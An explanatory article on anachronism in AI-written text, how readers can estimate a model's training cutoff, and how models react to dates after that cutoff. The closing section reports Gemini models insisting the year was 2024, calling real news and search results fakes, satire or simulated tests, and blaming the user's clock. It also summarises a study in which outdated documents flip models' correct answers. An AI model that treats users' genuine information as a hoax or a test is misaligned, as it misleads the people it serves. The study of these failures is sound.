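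A text can be outdated because of what it omits, even if every sentence is correct. For example, an article dated 2026 about how popes have changed the Catholic Church since 1960 might end with the election of Pope Francis in 2013 and some of his reforms. It doesn't mention that Francis died in April 2025 or that Leo XIV succeeded him the next month. A model with a cutoff in early 2025 would leave out both events, but so would an author who wrote the article in 2024 or thought it too early to judge the new pope.

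### What a stated date or a search tool removes

A model with today's date in its context can usually get the copyright line, the heading and the year in a search query right, because these need only a date. Wrong verb tenses may remain, as the verb test suggests. Outdated facts will remain too. For example, a model can't work out who is governor of Pennsylvania from the fact that it is November 2026. At most, the date can prompt it to look the name up.

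Search can correct only the facts that the model looks up. An assistant writing about a town's new tram lines may search for the opening date but take the mayor's name from its parameters, and the mayor may have lost an election since the model was trained. The text then combines recent news with an outdated name. A person could produce the same mixture by updating only part of an old article. To avoid outdated code, the model has to read the current documentation, which it may not do if the function looks familiar and the program runs.

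Omissions are harder to predict. A model can't search by name for an event it has no information about, so it finds the event only if a search on the wider subject brings it up. Almost any search about recent popes will bring up Leo XIV, but a search about the history of a small museum may not bring up the fire that closed it last month. The article will then give the opening hours as if the museum were still open.

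Search tools also leave traces. ChatGPT may add a tag with its name to the links it cites, and The Decoder reports that since February 2025 the chatbot has sometimes left placeholder codes where a link should be. Such traces can reveal that someone used a chatbot, but not what its cutoff is. They also don't prove that a chatbot wrote the text, because some editors use one only to find sources for existing sentences, as Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing points out.

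## What gives a model away when it writes about the past?

When a text is set before the model's cutoff, the problem is the opposite of an outdated reference, because the model knows too much. Suppose that someone asks an assistant for a soldier's letter from 1916 and gets this:

> France, 9 July 1916. Dear Mother, we are worn out but in good spirits. The sergeant thinks World War I will be over by Christmas.

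A letter dated 1916 that mentions "World War I" contains a premature reference. The name came into use around 1939, when people expected a second world war, so nobody could have written the letter in 1916.

Including the date 1916 in the request doesn't prevent the model from writing "World War I" in the letter, and may even encourage it. The date makes words that often occur near "1916" more likely, and most of the text that mentions 1916 comes from later histories, encyclopedias and novels, where "World War I" is one of the most common phrases. To get the letter right, the model has to favour what people wrote in 1916 over what people later wrote about that year.

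### Modern prose under an old date

A model can also get every fact right and still sound modern. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o paragraphs from books first published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year and asked it to continue in the same style. One paragraph from 1913 introduced the use of "cold light" in photography. GPT-4o wrote that cold light "has revolutionized the approach to capturing images under varying light conditions". Everything in this continuation was possible in 1913, but it reads like a modern product description.

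To measure the effect, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to estimate when a text was published, using a collection of American English from 1810 to 2009. They compared the estimated dates of the generated continuations with those of genuine passages using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and at most 1.

| Source of the continuation | Divergence from genuine prose |
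|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one example passage | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, 20 example passages | 0.350 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on period prose | 0.002 |
| GPT-1914, trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 | 0.006 |

RoBERTa's estimated dates for GPT-4o's prose peaked in the twenty-first century, and showing GPT-4o more examples didn't help. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on about 2,000 passages removed nearly all of the difference. But RoBERTa had learned only to guess dates, probably from coarse features of style, so the researchers also asked people.

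The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently when the passages were written. For example, Alsace was then part of Germany, and many doctors blamed beriberi, a vitamin deficiency, on a fungus. A 1913 description of sunrise on the moon is full of colour because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without air. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and had the models answer it.

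Three experts first judged answers one at a time. They accepted 48% of GPT-4o mini's answers as plausible for 1914, 64% of GPT-4o's and 80% of the fine-tuned model's. They found the task difficult and often had to look things up. They didn't judge any genuine passages in the same way, so it is unclear how good 80% is.

In a second test, other experts had to pick the genuine passage from a set that also included three generated answers. They were right 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. The experts could therefore tell the difference better than chance, but they were often wrong even with the genuine passage in front of them. Someone who has only the soldier's letter would probably do worse.

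Readers could identify some answers as a model's without being experts. Depending on the model, up to 20% of answers contained a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", followed by a fact that a writer in 1914 could not have known.

### Newer models overdo the period

Models newer than GPT-4o are much better at writing prose that matches a target date. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write like people in particular settings between 1831 and 1930, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. One classifier estimated the date of each answer. Another, trained to separate genuine historical prose from model-written imitations, scored each answer's authenticity on a scale where genuine prose would get about 100.

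| Model | Average dating error | Authenticity score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.1 years too late | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 years too late | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period prose | 2.9 years too late | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 6.6 years too late | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.0 years too late | 23.7 |

GPT-6 Astra's prose seems to date from roughly the right period, but a classifier can still easily recognise it as imitation, partly because of exaggeration. In dialogue for nineteenth-century novels, models often add "thee" and "thou" where they don't belong and make female characters too pious. Underwood and colleagues call such dialogue "Wardour Street", after a London street once known for imitation antiques. The added words are too old for the period, so a reader who looks only for modern vocabulary will miss them.

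Models can often distinguish their own flawed answers from genuine ones. When the researchers showed each model its own low-scoring answers beside the genuine ones, reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) picked the genuine one 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reader could make the same comparison, but would first need a genuine passage on the same subject from the same period.

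### Telling a model to ignore what came later

Economists and other researchers often want a model to ignore later events for a different reason. They test its forecasts on past events, and the test is worthless if the model's training data included the results. In one experiment, Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa gave GPT-4 company earnings calls from before the pandemic and asked it to list the risks ahead, and it sometimes mentioned Covid.

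In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in four tasks. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro a date to treat as today and counted "leakage", meaning answers or claims that depended on later information. For the share-price and event tasks, they used only cases where the model knew the later fact when asked directly. The ranges below cover the three models.

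| Task | Date only | Date and a ban on later information | Model checks its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a share price one year ahead | 36–87% | 6–44% | 5–26% |
| Give the exact date of an event one week ahead | 60–97% | 27–98% | 3–34% |
| List facts about a subject | 13–20% | 10–21% | 13–23% |
| List notable research papers | 66–82% | 77–86% | 39–81% |

The ban worked best on share prices, where an answer counted as leaked if it came within 3% of the real price. But GPT-4o may have avoided leaks by producing wild guesses, since the average gap between its predictions and human analysts' rose from $72 to $491.

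The prompts were much less useful on the two listing tasks, which are closer to ordinary writing. The figures for these tasks need some care, though. The models had to name papers from the first part of a given year, so a paper that came out a few months too late counted as a failure. For the subject facts, the researchers compared an old version of a Wikipedia article with the latest one, so an old fact that editors added only recently could look like leakage.

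Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the instruction. They had the model restate its cutoff in a short sentence, then recall relevant facts and their years, before answering. The table shows how often GPT-4o failed to answer as if it had the earlier cutoff.

| Type of question | Plain instruction | "Let's think step by step" | Restate and recall |
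|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that have changed | 35% | 29% | 26% |
| Words that have changed meaning | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| Consequences of later events | 50% | 75% | 34% |

The last type doesn't mention the later event. For example, a model trained on text about the pandemic might be asked, as of 2019, how a cruise line's bookings will change over the next two years, and it has to leave the pandemic out without any reminder. Step-by-step reasoning made this much harder for GPT-4o. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning brings up the facts the model should ignore.

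Reasoning can also reduce errors, however. The same researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, under cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. It wrongly answered yes 28% of the time with the plain instruction, 18% with step-by-step reasoning and about 10% with the restate-and-recall prompt. With the plain instruction, it failed more often when the cutoff fell in the year of the event (33%) than nine years earlier (25%). Liu and colleagues found the same pattern over shorter gaps. A made-up diary entry from the week before a famous disaster may therefore be more likely to reveal knowledge of the disaster than one from the previous decade.

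All of these methods leave the model unchanged. *TEMPO* (2026) instead describes training two of Alibaba's Qwen models to respect a date.

### Slips that only a specialist would notice

Some later knowledge is much harder to spot than a mention of Covid. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play an economic analyst at 5 p.m. on every day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014. The model had to name the latest available release of each of 13 monthly statistics, such as consumer prices, and it answered each question ten times. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one statistic cited figures that hadn't come out yet.

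No single statistic caused errors on more than 7% of days, but the days with errors differed from one statistic to the next. The errors tended to fall just before a release. For example, the model treated the December 2014 unemployment figures as available in early January, when they would normally have been, but they came out unusually late, on January 9.

The researchers noticed that the model was often too cautious and cited old figures, so they told it to choose the newer release if it was at least 51% sure. This made its answers on construction spending more accurate, but it made those on consumer prices worse because the model now cited too many unreleased figures.

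A number can also reflect later knowledge. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of economic growth and then revise it. When Crane and colleagues asked a model for the first estimate, its answers behaved like a blend of about two-thirds first estimate and one-third revised figure. If a novelist used such a number in a scene set in 2014, hardly any reader would notice.

### Models trained only on old text

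The most thorough remedy is to keep later text out of the training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe how they trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. For comparison, the project's model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also offers a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of training computation but modern data.

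Talkie can nevertheless produce some facts from after 1930. When one version was asked who was president of the United States in 1936, its answer named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such information can enter the training data through a modern document with the wrong date in its catalogue entry, or a recent introduction to an old book. The developers filtered the data for anachronisms, but the filter missed some.

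Post-training also introduced modern habits. The developers first used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works as example answers, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade Talkie's replies. After this stage, an earlier, smaller version answered in listicles, the numbered or bulleted lists common on websites.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues tried to avoid this in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They built the example answers for TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff, from the words of old documents, apart from a short list of common function words. They then asked several historical models about events from 1700 to 2025. Talkie's chat version showed some knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, compared with 0.3% to 0.6% for the versions of TypewriterLM. These rates are low, but the models also knew little about events before their cutoffs. Talkie gave a correct year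 and explanation for 34.5% of those earlier events, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running series that began before 1913. The library catalogue gave the year each series started, so later volumes got through the filter. The researchers warn that later social values could have got in the same way and would be much harder to detect.

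Others have built similar models with different cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) covers Polish text from before 1918 and mentions Ranke-4B, a model family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. But a cutoff doesn't enable a model to match the style of a particular decade before it. On the Chronologic test, the chat version of Talkie wrote prose that seemed 12.6 years too late on average, perhaps because more of its training text comes from later decades.

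### Facts, style and the human novelist

A slip of fact and a slip of style are different kinds of evidence. The mention of World War I refutes the date on the soldier's letter, but it would look the same from a forger in 1950 as from a model in 2026. (Turning it into a date for the model's training takes further steps.)

A slip of style rarely proves anything alone, because somebody in 1913 could have written almost any single modern-sounding sentence. Proof takes a longer passage, and preferably genuine prose from the period to compare it with. But style can suggest what kind of author wrote the text, which a factual anachronism can't. For example, a language model might interrupt a letter to explain what people in 1916 didn't know yet, which a forger in 1950 wouldn't do.

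Historical novelists make both kinds of slip. In *A Traveller at the Gates of Wisdom* (2020), John Boyne included a recipe for red dye in an ancient setting, with ingredients that exist only in a Legend of Zelda video game. He had found them through a web search. Novelists also use modern language on purpose, since few readers want a whole novel in authentic sixth-century speech.

Novelists usually make factual slips because they don't know when something began or didn't check, whereas the models in the tests above often gave the correct date when asked directly but used the later fact anyway. Obvious errors are unlikely from either. A novelist who knows when the telephone was invented is unlikely to put one in a medieval castle, and a current model probably wouldn't give a Victorian character a mobile phone. Subtler hindsight is harder for people to avoid. Since the 1970s, psychologists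 have found that people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so a novelist's characters may also foresee a war more clearly than people did at the time.

It is unknown how well the style tests would separate a novelist from a model. Underwood and colleagues didn't measure human performance on Chronologic. They trained their authenticity classifier to separate model-written prose from genuine historical prose, without examples from modern novelists, so it might also give a low score to a good novelist's imitation of prose from 1884.

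## How closely can a reader estimate when the model was trained?

A reader can usually narrow the end of a model's training data to a window of several months at best from a single text. The newest event the text mentions sets the earliest possible date, and the earliest change it misses suggests the latest date. The latest date is much less reliable, because models often miss changes that their training data covers.

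### A worked example

Suppose a parish in Ohio puts an undated guide for volunteers on its website, and a reader already has good reason to think that a language model wrote it:

> Welcome to the parish office! The spare keys are behind the portrait of Pope Leo XIV. We mail about 200 letters a month at 73 cents a stamp, so please use email when you can.

The cardinals elected Leo XIV on May 8, 2025, and stamps went up to 78 cents on July 13. On a simple reading, the training data ends between those dates, a window of about two months.

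The start of the window is fairly certain, because no model could have learned the new pope's name before May 8. The main risk is that the parish secretary put the name in the prompt, since the training data could then end years earlier.

The end of the window needs a bigger correction. Stamps had cost 73 cents for a year, so in the autumn of 2025 the web probably still had far more pages with the old price than the new one. A model with data up to that autumn could easily repeat the old price. In *HindsightBench*, a test of how much models remember about past markets, Jia (2026) found that the models' knowledge ended as much as eight months before the cutoff their developers reported. Adding eight months to July 2025 moves the end of the window to March 2026.

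The reader can check this against evidence from outside the text. If a web archive saved a copy of the guide on June 1, 2026, the developer must have released the model by then, and the training data must have ended earlier. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists release dates and reported cutoffs for several recent models. The shortest gap between the two is about three months, for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training data ended in July 2025 and which was released that October. A similar gap here would put the end of the data at about March 1, 2026. The corrected window is therefore about ten months long, from May 2025 to the end of February 2026.

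Suppose the guide has one more sentence: "Father Tom drafts the bulletin with GPT-5, so please check it for mistakes." The guide now mentions a product from August 7, 2025, but misses a stamp price change from July, so the simple window would start in August and end in July. Unless the prompt mentioned GPT-5, the reader should trust the mention and move the start of the window to August 7. In that case, the model got the stamp price wrong even though the change came before its cutoff.

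### What twelve missing events are worth

The guide mentions nothing that happened after August 2025, but this is a poor reason to end the window there. If a text has probability $q$ of mentioning each of $n$ events that the model knows about, and the mentions are independent, the probability that it mentions none of them is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If a text had a 10% chance of mentioning each of 12 events, one a month for a year, it would mention none of them with probability $0.9^{12}$, or 28%. If the chance were 40% per event, that probability would fall to 0.2%. A parish guide may have less than a 1% chance of mentioning each event, and even at 1%, a model that knew about all 12 would leave them all out 89% of the time.

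If a text has a 10% chance of mentioning something from any given month the model knows about, the probability that it mentions nothing from a run of such months falls below 5% only when the run reaches 29 months. At 40%, which might be realistic for a weekly news summary or a long article about AI companies, six months are enough. Even then, the last few months before the cutoff are hard to date this way, because the model has seen little text about them and may be less likely to mention them.

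### Why knowledge can be older than the data

A model can know about an event in August and miss a change in July because its effective cutoff differs from one subject to another. The term "effective cutoff" comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*. They wanted to know which version of a frequently edited document a model had learned best, so they measured its perplexity on versions from different dates. For a text of $N$ words, perplexity is

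$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right).$$

A model that gave every word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Perplexity is lower for text that is more familiar to the model.

The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they averaged each model's perplexity over the articles, leaving out the most extreme values. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

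For three families of models trained on a collection called the Pile, the lowest point was March 2020, the same month as the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model's lowest point was in mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues could search RedPajama's training data for the reason. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies large parts of the web. A new crawl collects whatever is online at the time, including old pages and out-of-date copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text the researchers found in the data came from versions older than 2023.

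Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses many copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The developers of another model, FalconRW, left Wikipedia's own website out of the training data, but copies of its pages from other sites still got in. The model best matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020.

Removing duplicates can even make a model's knowledge older. The Pile's developers deliberately included their 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. Versions of Pythia trained on the Pile without duplicates had an earlier effective cutoff, because the extra 2020 copies were no longer there to outweigh older copies from the web.

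The method finds the version of Wikipedia that a model has learned best, which may be years older than the newest text in its training data. This helps explain why the method did worse than the verb test in the Stanford comparison.

The researchers could check their explanation only because the training data was public. They also tried the method on closed models but couldn't verify those results (Ai2, *Tracing knowledge cutoffs*, 2025).

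### Reported and measured cutoffs

Researchers can also measure a cutoff by asking a model about dated events and looking for the point where its answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* does this with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, or about seven a week. The questions cover events chosen to be hard to predict. One asks who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looks for sudden drops in the average score. The table compares the dates of these drops with the cutoff stated by each model's developer and the cutoff the model itself gave when asked.

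| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
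| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

For most of these models, the last break is within three months of the developer's date. The exception is GPT-OSS-120B, whose break is ten months early. The models' own answers are much less accurate. Grok 4's answer was about a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B's was almost three years too early.

Several models have more than one break. Claude Sonnet 4 has two, in February 2023 and December 2024. It averaged 1.25 points per question before the first, 0.93 between them and 0.05 after the second. *LLMLagBench* suggests that the main collection of training text may have ended in early 2023, with a smaller amount of later text added afterwards. A model like that could mention an event from autumn 2024 and still miss many changes from 2023.

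But one reason to doubt this explanation is that 13 of the 35 models in the benchmark's full results, from nine different developers, have a break in February 2023. So many companies are unlikely to have finished a stage of data collection in the same month. The questions may get harder at that point, or some widely used source of training text may end there.

Li and colleagues tested for this problem in their own benchmark, *FinCutBench*, which has 200 multiple-choice questions a month about Chinese and American financial news. They gave the same questions to older models. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points between the first and last four months of its test period, while the older models' accuracy fell by about 4 points, so harder questions can't account for most of Astra's drop.

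Their method fits the monthly scores with a line that starts high, slopes down and then levels off. The measured date in the next table is the first month at the lower level, so a result of June means the model still did somewhat better in May. To get the range, the researchers repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and took the middle 90% of the dates.

| Model | Release | Reported cutoff | First month at the lower level | Range |
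|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 15, 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2, 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 7, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |

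The reported dates can mean different things. The February 2025 date for Claude Haiku 4.5 is when Anthropic considers the model's reliable knowledge to end, five months before its training data ends. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but January 2025 for some subjects.

The decline can also be slow. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and reached the lower level eight months later. The date of the decline also varied by subject: March 2026 for questions about market movements, June for industries and August for economic policy. The researchers found no clear decline in its answers about individual shares and funds.

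Some models can't be dated this way. The small Qwen3.5-4B showed no significant decline anywhere between January 2023 and March 2026. The larger Qwen3.5-122B had a measured date of December 2025, but the range went back to February of that year.

Even with thousands of questions, researchers can get very different dates for the same model. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on American share prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions. Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge of these topics ended in mid-2021, two years before the last break in its knowledge of the news and about two and a half years before Meta's reported cutoff. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its reported cutoff of September 2024.

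### Knowledge from after the reported cutoff

GPT-5.6 Sol's result suggests that a model can also know about events after its reported cutoff. Its accuracy was apparently still above the lower level in May 2026, three months after the date OpenAI gives. But the range includes March, so the true gap may be much smaller.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give a possible example from GPT-4o, which has a reported cutoff of October 2023. When they asked the model when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no record of a meeting. After they added a system prompt that put its knowledge cutoff in November 2023, it gave the correct date and city, November 15 in San Francisco.

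The researchers point out that this doesn't prove that the model had later information. In October, newspapers were already discussing a possible November visit, so the day might have been a guess. But later information is plausible, because the examples and feedback used in post-training can be newer than the reported cutoff. The researchers recommend leaving a few months' margin after the reported cutoff when a test depends on the model having no information about what happened.

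Paleka and colleagues also treat the release date as an upper limit on a model's cutoff, but note that a system prompt can supply newer facts. They cite a report that Anthropic used the Claude app's system prompt to tell a model with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump had been inaugurated on January 20, 2025. If that model called Trump the president in an article, a reader could not use that statement to estimate when the model's training data ended.

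### One fixed text or a model that answers questions

A reader with only the parish guide can't use any of these tests. The guide contains two or three datable facts, and the reader can't get more. Someone who can question the model can choose which events to ask about, so the model's failure to recognize an event is far more informative than the event's absence from a finished text.

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of questions about events in its training data. If that data covers a given month, the probability that the model gets three questions about the month wrong is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. For a model that correctly answers only 36% of such questions, the probability is 26%, so the questioner needs many more wrong answers for equally strong evidence that the training data ends before that month.

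The questions have to be hard to guess. Even an old model can answer when Cinco de Mayo fell in 2021, and it has a 50% chance of naming the winner of a tennis match if the question names both players. Refusals also complicate the estimate, because a developer may have trained the model to decline questions about events after a certain date. Grok 4 refused 6.5% of the news questions before its first break and 77% after its last. Its refusals began close to the developer's reported cutoff, but another model might refuse questions it could have answered.

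Asking a model whether it knows a fact is also a poor substitute for testing the model. Qian and colleagues had models choose an answer and, separately, report whether they knew it. GPT-5 reported knowing 38% of the facts but got 76% right on the main set of questions. It got 61% right even among the facts it reported not knowing, where guessing would have given about 27%. Two small Qwen models instead reported knowing about 70% of the facts but got just over a third right.

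Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also measure its perplexity on old documents or use the verb test, which was off by 0.85 years on average for base models. But all these tests apply to the model the reader can access now, which may not be the one that wrote the text. If the parish uses a chatbot on its website today, the company that runs the chatbot may have switched models since someone generated the guide.

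### Search results, fine-tuning and older models' text

A search tool can distort both ends of the window. It can supply the new pope's name to a model trained before his election, or an old stamp price to a model trained after the increase.

An outdated page can even make a model answer incorrectly when it would otherwise be right. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice, law, software or platform rules had changed. They took the questions each model answered correctly on its own and asked them again with one outdated document in the context. Llama changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and Qwen changed 37%, although the prompt contained no instruction to trust the document. In another test, GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 correct answers about medicine.

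Telling the model the date did little to prevent this. In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues paired the same old document with two dates for "today", one before the rule changed and one after, and the answers mostly stayed the same. When the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50. Web pages seldom include that information. An article that a 2026 model wrote with search turned on might therefore recommend a treatment that doctors had already abandoned, and a reader could conclude that the model was trained years earlier than it was.

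The dates on web pages can also mislead the reader. Paleka and colleagues searched for pages about the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo from before October 2024 and found one dated January 14, 2024. It mentioned the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. The site had presumably updated the page without changing the date.

Fine-tuning can add recent facts to an old model. A company that sells software to churches might take an open-weight model with a 2023 cutoff and fine-tune it on its own manuals from late 2025. The model could then mention Leo XIV in one sentence and give a 2023 stamp price in the next. The mention of Leo XIV, which sets the start of the reader's window, would date the fine-tuning data, while the outdated price would date the original training data. Both dates would be correct, but a reader who combined them would be treating two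 sets of data as one.

Text from older models can instead make a model's training data seem to end earlier than it does. Many developers now train on synthetic data, and web crawls also pick up chatbot answers that people have posted. Such text can repeat an older model's outdated claims about what is current. This may be why GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gave its own cutoff as September 2021. That is the reported cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers were widespread on the web by 2023. *LLMLagBench* offers different explanations, such as post-training that made the model too cautious in describing its own knowledge. Developers rarely publish enough about their data for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

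### From a window to a list of models

A reader who has corrected the window can compare it with the cutoffs that developers publish. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models generate research ideas, lists August 2025 for GPT-5.4, July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and January 2025 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) lists May 2025 for Grok 4.1 Fast and January 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek states only that it collected some of the data for DeepSeek-V4-Flash no later than about May 2025, while Jia estimated an effective cutoff of July 2025.

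Without the sentence about GPT-5, the parish guide's window runs from May 2025 to February 2026. Four models from different companies all fit that window: Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol's reported cutoff of February 16, 2026 also falls within it, but OpenAI released that model in July, after the archive saved the guide. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B fit only if the pope's name came from the prompt, a search or later training.

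The secretary almost certainly put in the prompt that Father Tom uses GPT-5, since a model asked to write a parish guide would be unlikely to invent that. If so, the other three models on this list are still possible. The sentence would leave only GPT-5.4 if the model had added the detail itself.

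## What do models conclude when they are shown a date after their cutoff?

Suppose a parish secretary pastes this week's bulletin, dated 8 February 2026, into an assistant and asks for a summary. The assistant's training data ends in January 2025, so it contains only plans and predictions about 2026. The simplest explanation is that a year has passed since the data ended. But the date could be a mistake, such as a typing error or a computer clock set to the wrong year. The bulletin could also be fiction, or something made up to test the model.

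In all of these cases, some time has passed since the training data ended, because nobody can send a model a typing error, a short story or a test question until the developer has trained it. A prompt can therefore be a test even though time has passed, and the only question left is whether this particular date is right.

### Why a date after the cutoff is usually genuine

The gap between cutoff and release was about three months for Claude Haiku 4.5 and four for GPT-6 Astra. It was longer for Gemini 3, which Google released on November 18, 2025, with training data that ran only through 2024, according to a TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana. People then keep using a model for a year or more.

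Suppose the secretary's assistant came out in November 2025, ten months after its data ended, and people use it evenly over the following 20 months. If the date on this week's bulletin is genuine, it could fall in any of those 20 months, so the chance that it falls in February 2026 is 1 in 20. If the date is false, suppose it could be any of the 120 months in the ten years after the cutoff. Then

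$$\frac{P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{Feb 2026})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{Feb 2026})} = \frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{1/20}{1/120},$$

and the last factor is 6. If one in ten of the dates that users give a model is false, the odds start at 9 to 1 and rise to 54 to 1, which makes the date 98% likely to be genuine. Even if half of all such dates were false, this one would be 86% likely to be genuine.

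False dates probably aren't spread so evenly, since a typing error tends to produce a year close to the right one. In a much less favourable case, all the false dates would fall in the same 20 months as the genuine ones, so February 2026 would be no evidence either way and the odds would stay at 9 to 1.

However, a bulletin from a distant year such as 2033 is probably fiction or a mistake, because hardly anybody will be using this assistant then.

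When the context contains no date, the same assumptions give a best guess of September 2026, which is 20 months after the cutoff and the middle of the period of use. The cutoff itself, January 2025, is a bad guess because nobody outside the company could use the model until ten months later. *LLMLagBench* found that models tend to put their own cutoffs too early, so a model that starts from its own estimate of its cutoff should move its guess later to compensate.

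### Wrong clocks, fakes and satire

Some models have attributed the date to an error or a test rather than to the passage of time. In April 2025, a user posted an example on Google's developer forum under the title *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025). While helping with a script, the model had described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and said the clock on the user's computer was wrong. The user replied that it was April 3, 2025. In its reasoning, the model then listed a typing error as the most likely explanation, followed by a user who really thought it was 2025, a test, and the wrong clock again. It answered that the date was April 3, 2024, "according to my internal system clock".

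A language model has no clock. Gemini had apparently taken the day and month from the user's message and changed the year to the one it assumed was current. Other users explained that Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out the models, doesn't supply the date unless someone turns on a tool that can find it. One of them said he had asked for help with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a network. The model kept attributing the fault to a wrong date, and he looked for one before he realised that the model had the wrong year.

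The best-known case involves Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, who tried Gemini 3 the day before its release. BusinessGhana reports that the model kept responding that it was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and pointed out supposed "dead giveaways". He then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. When he turned it on, the model found the news, wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and apologised.

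*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes Karpathy's account, which the news report leaves out in part: he thought he had been using an earlier version with a "stale system prompt". If that prompt gave an old date, the model was following an instruction as well as its training data, so the exchange is weaker evidence about the version Google released.

Gemini was also right that the articles proved little, because anyone can fake an article. But it wrongly treated an elaborate hoax as more likely than the passage of a year. The search results that changed its answer were also only text in its context, which a determined hoaxer could have faked.

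Gemini 3 Pro didn't always conclude from search results that the date was real. In February 2026, a user published excerpts from its reasoning on four questions about current affairs.

| Question | How the reasoning explained what it found |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | News from 2026 about a second Trump term looked like satire or an alternate reality |
| Which language models are at the frontier? | GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 were speculative or fictional |
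| What about the vice president hosting *The Charlie Kirk Show*? | The search results were almost certainly simulated, as part of a test |
| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | The clock was wrong, the user wanted predictions, the setting was fictional, or this was a test |

For the question about the vice president, the context gave the date as February 12, 2026. The model's reasoning cited the date as further evidence of a test. On the last question, its reasoning briefly included the possibility that it was a future model with future data, which was close to the truth.

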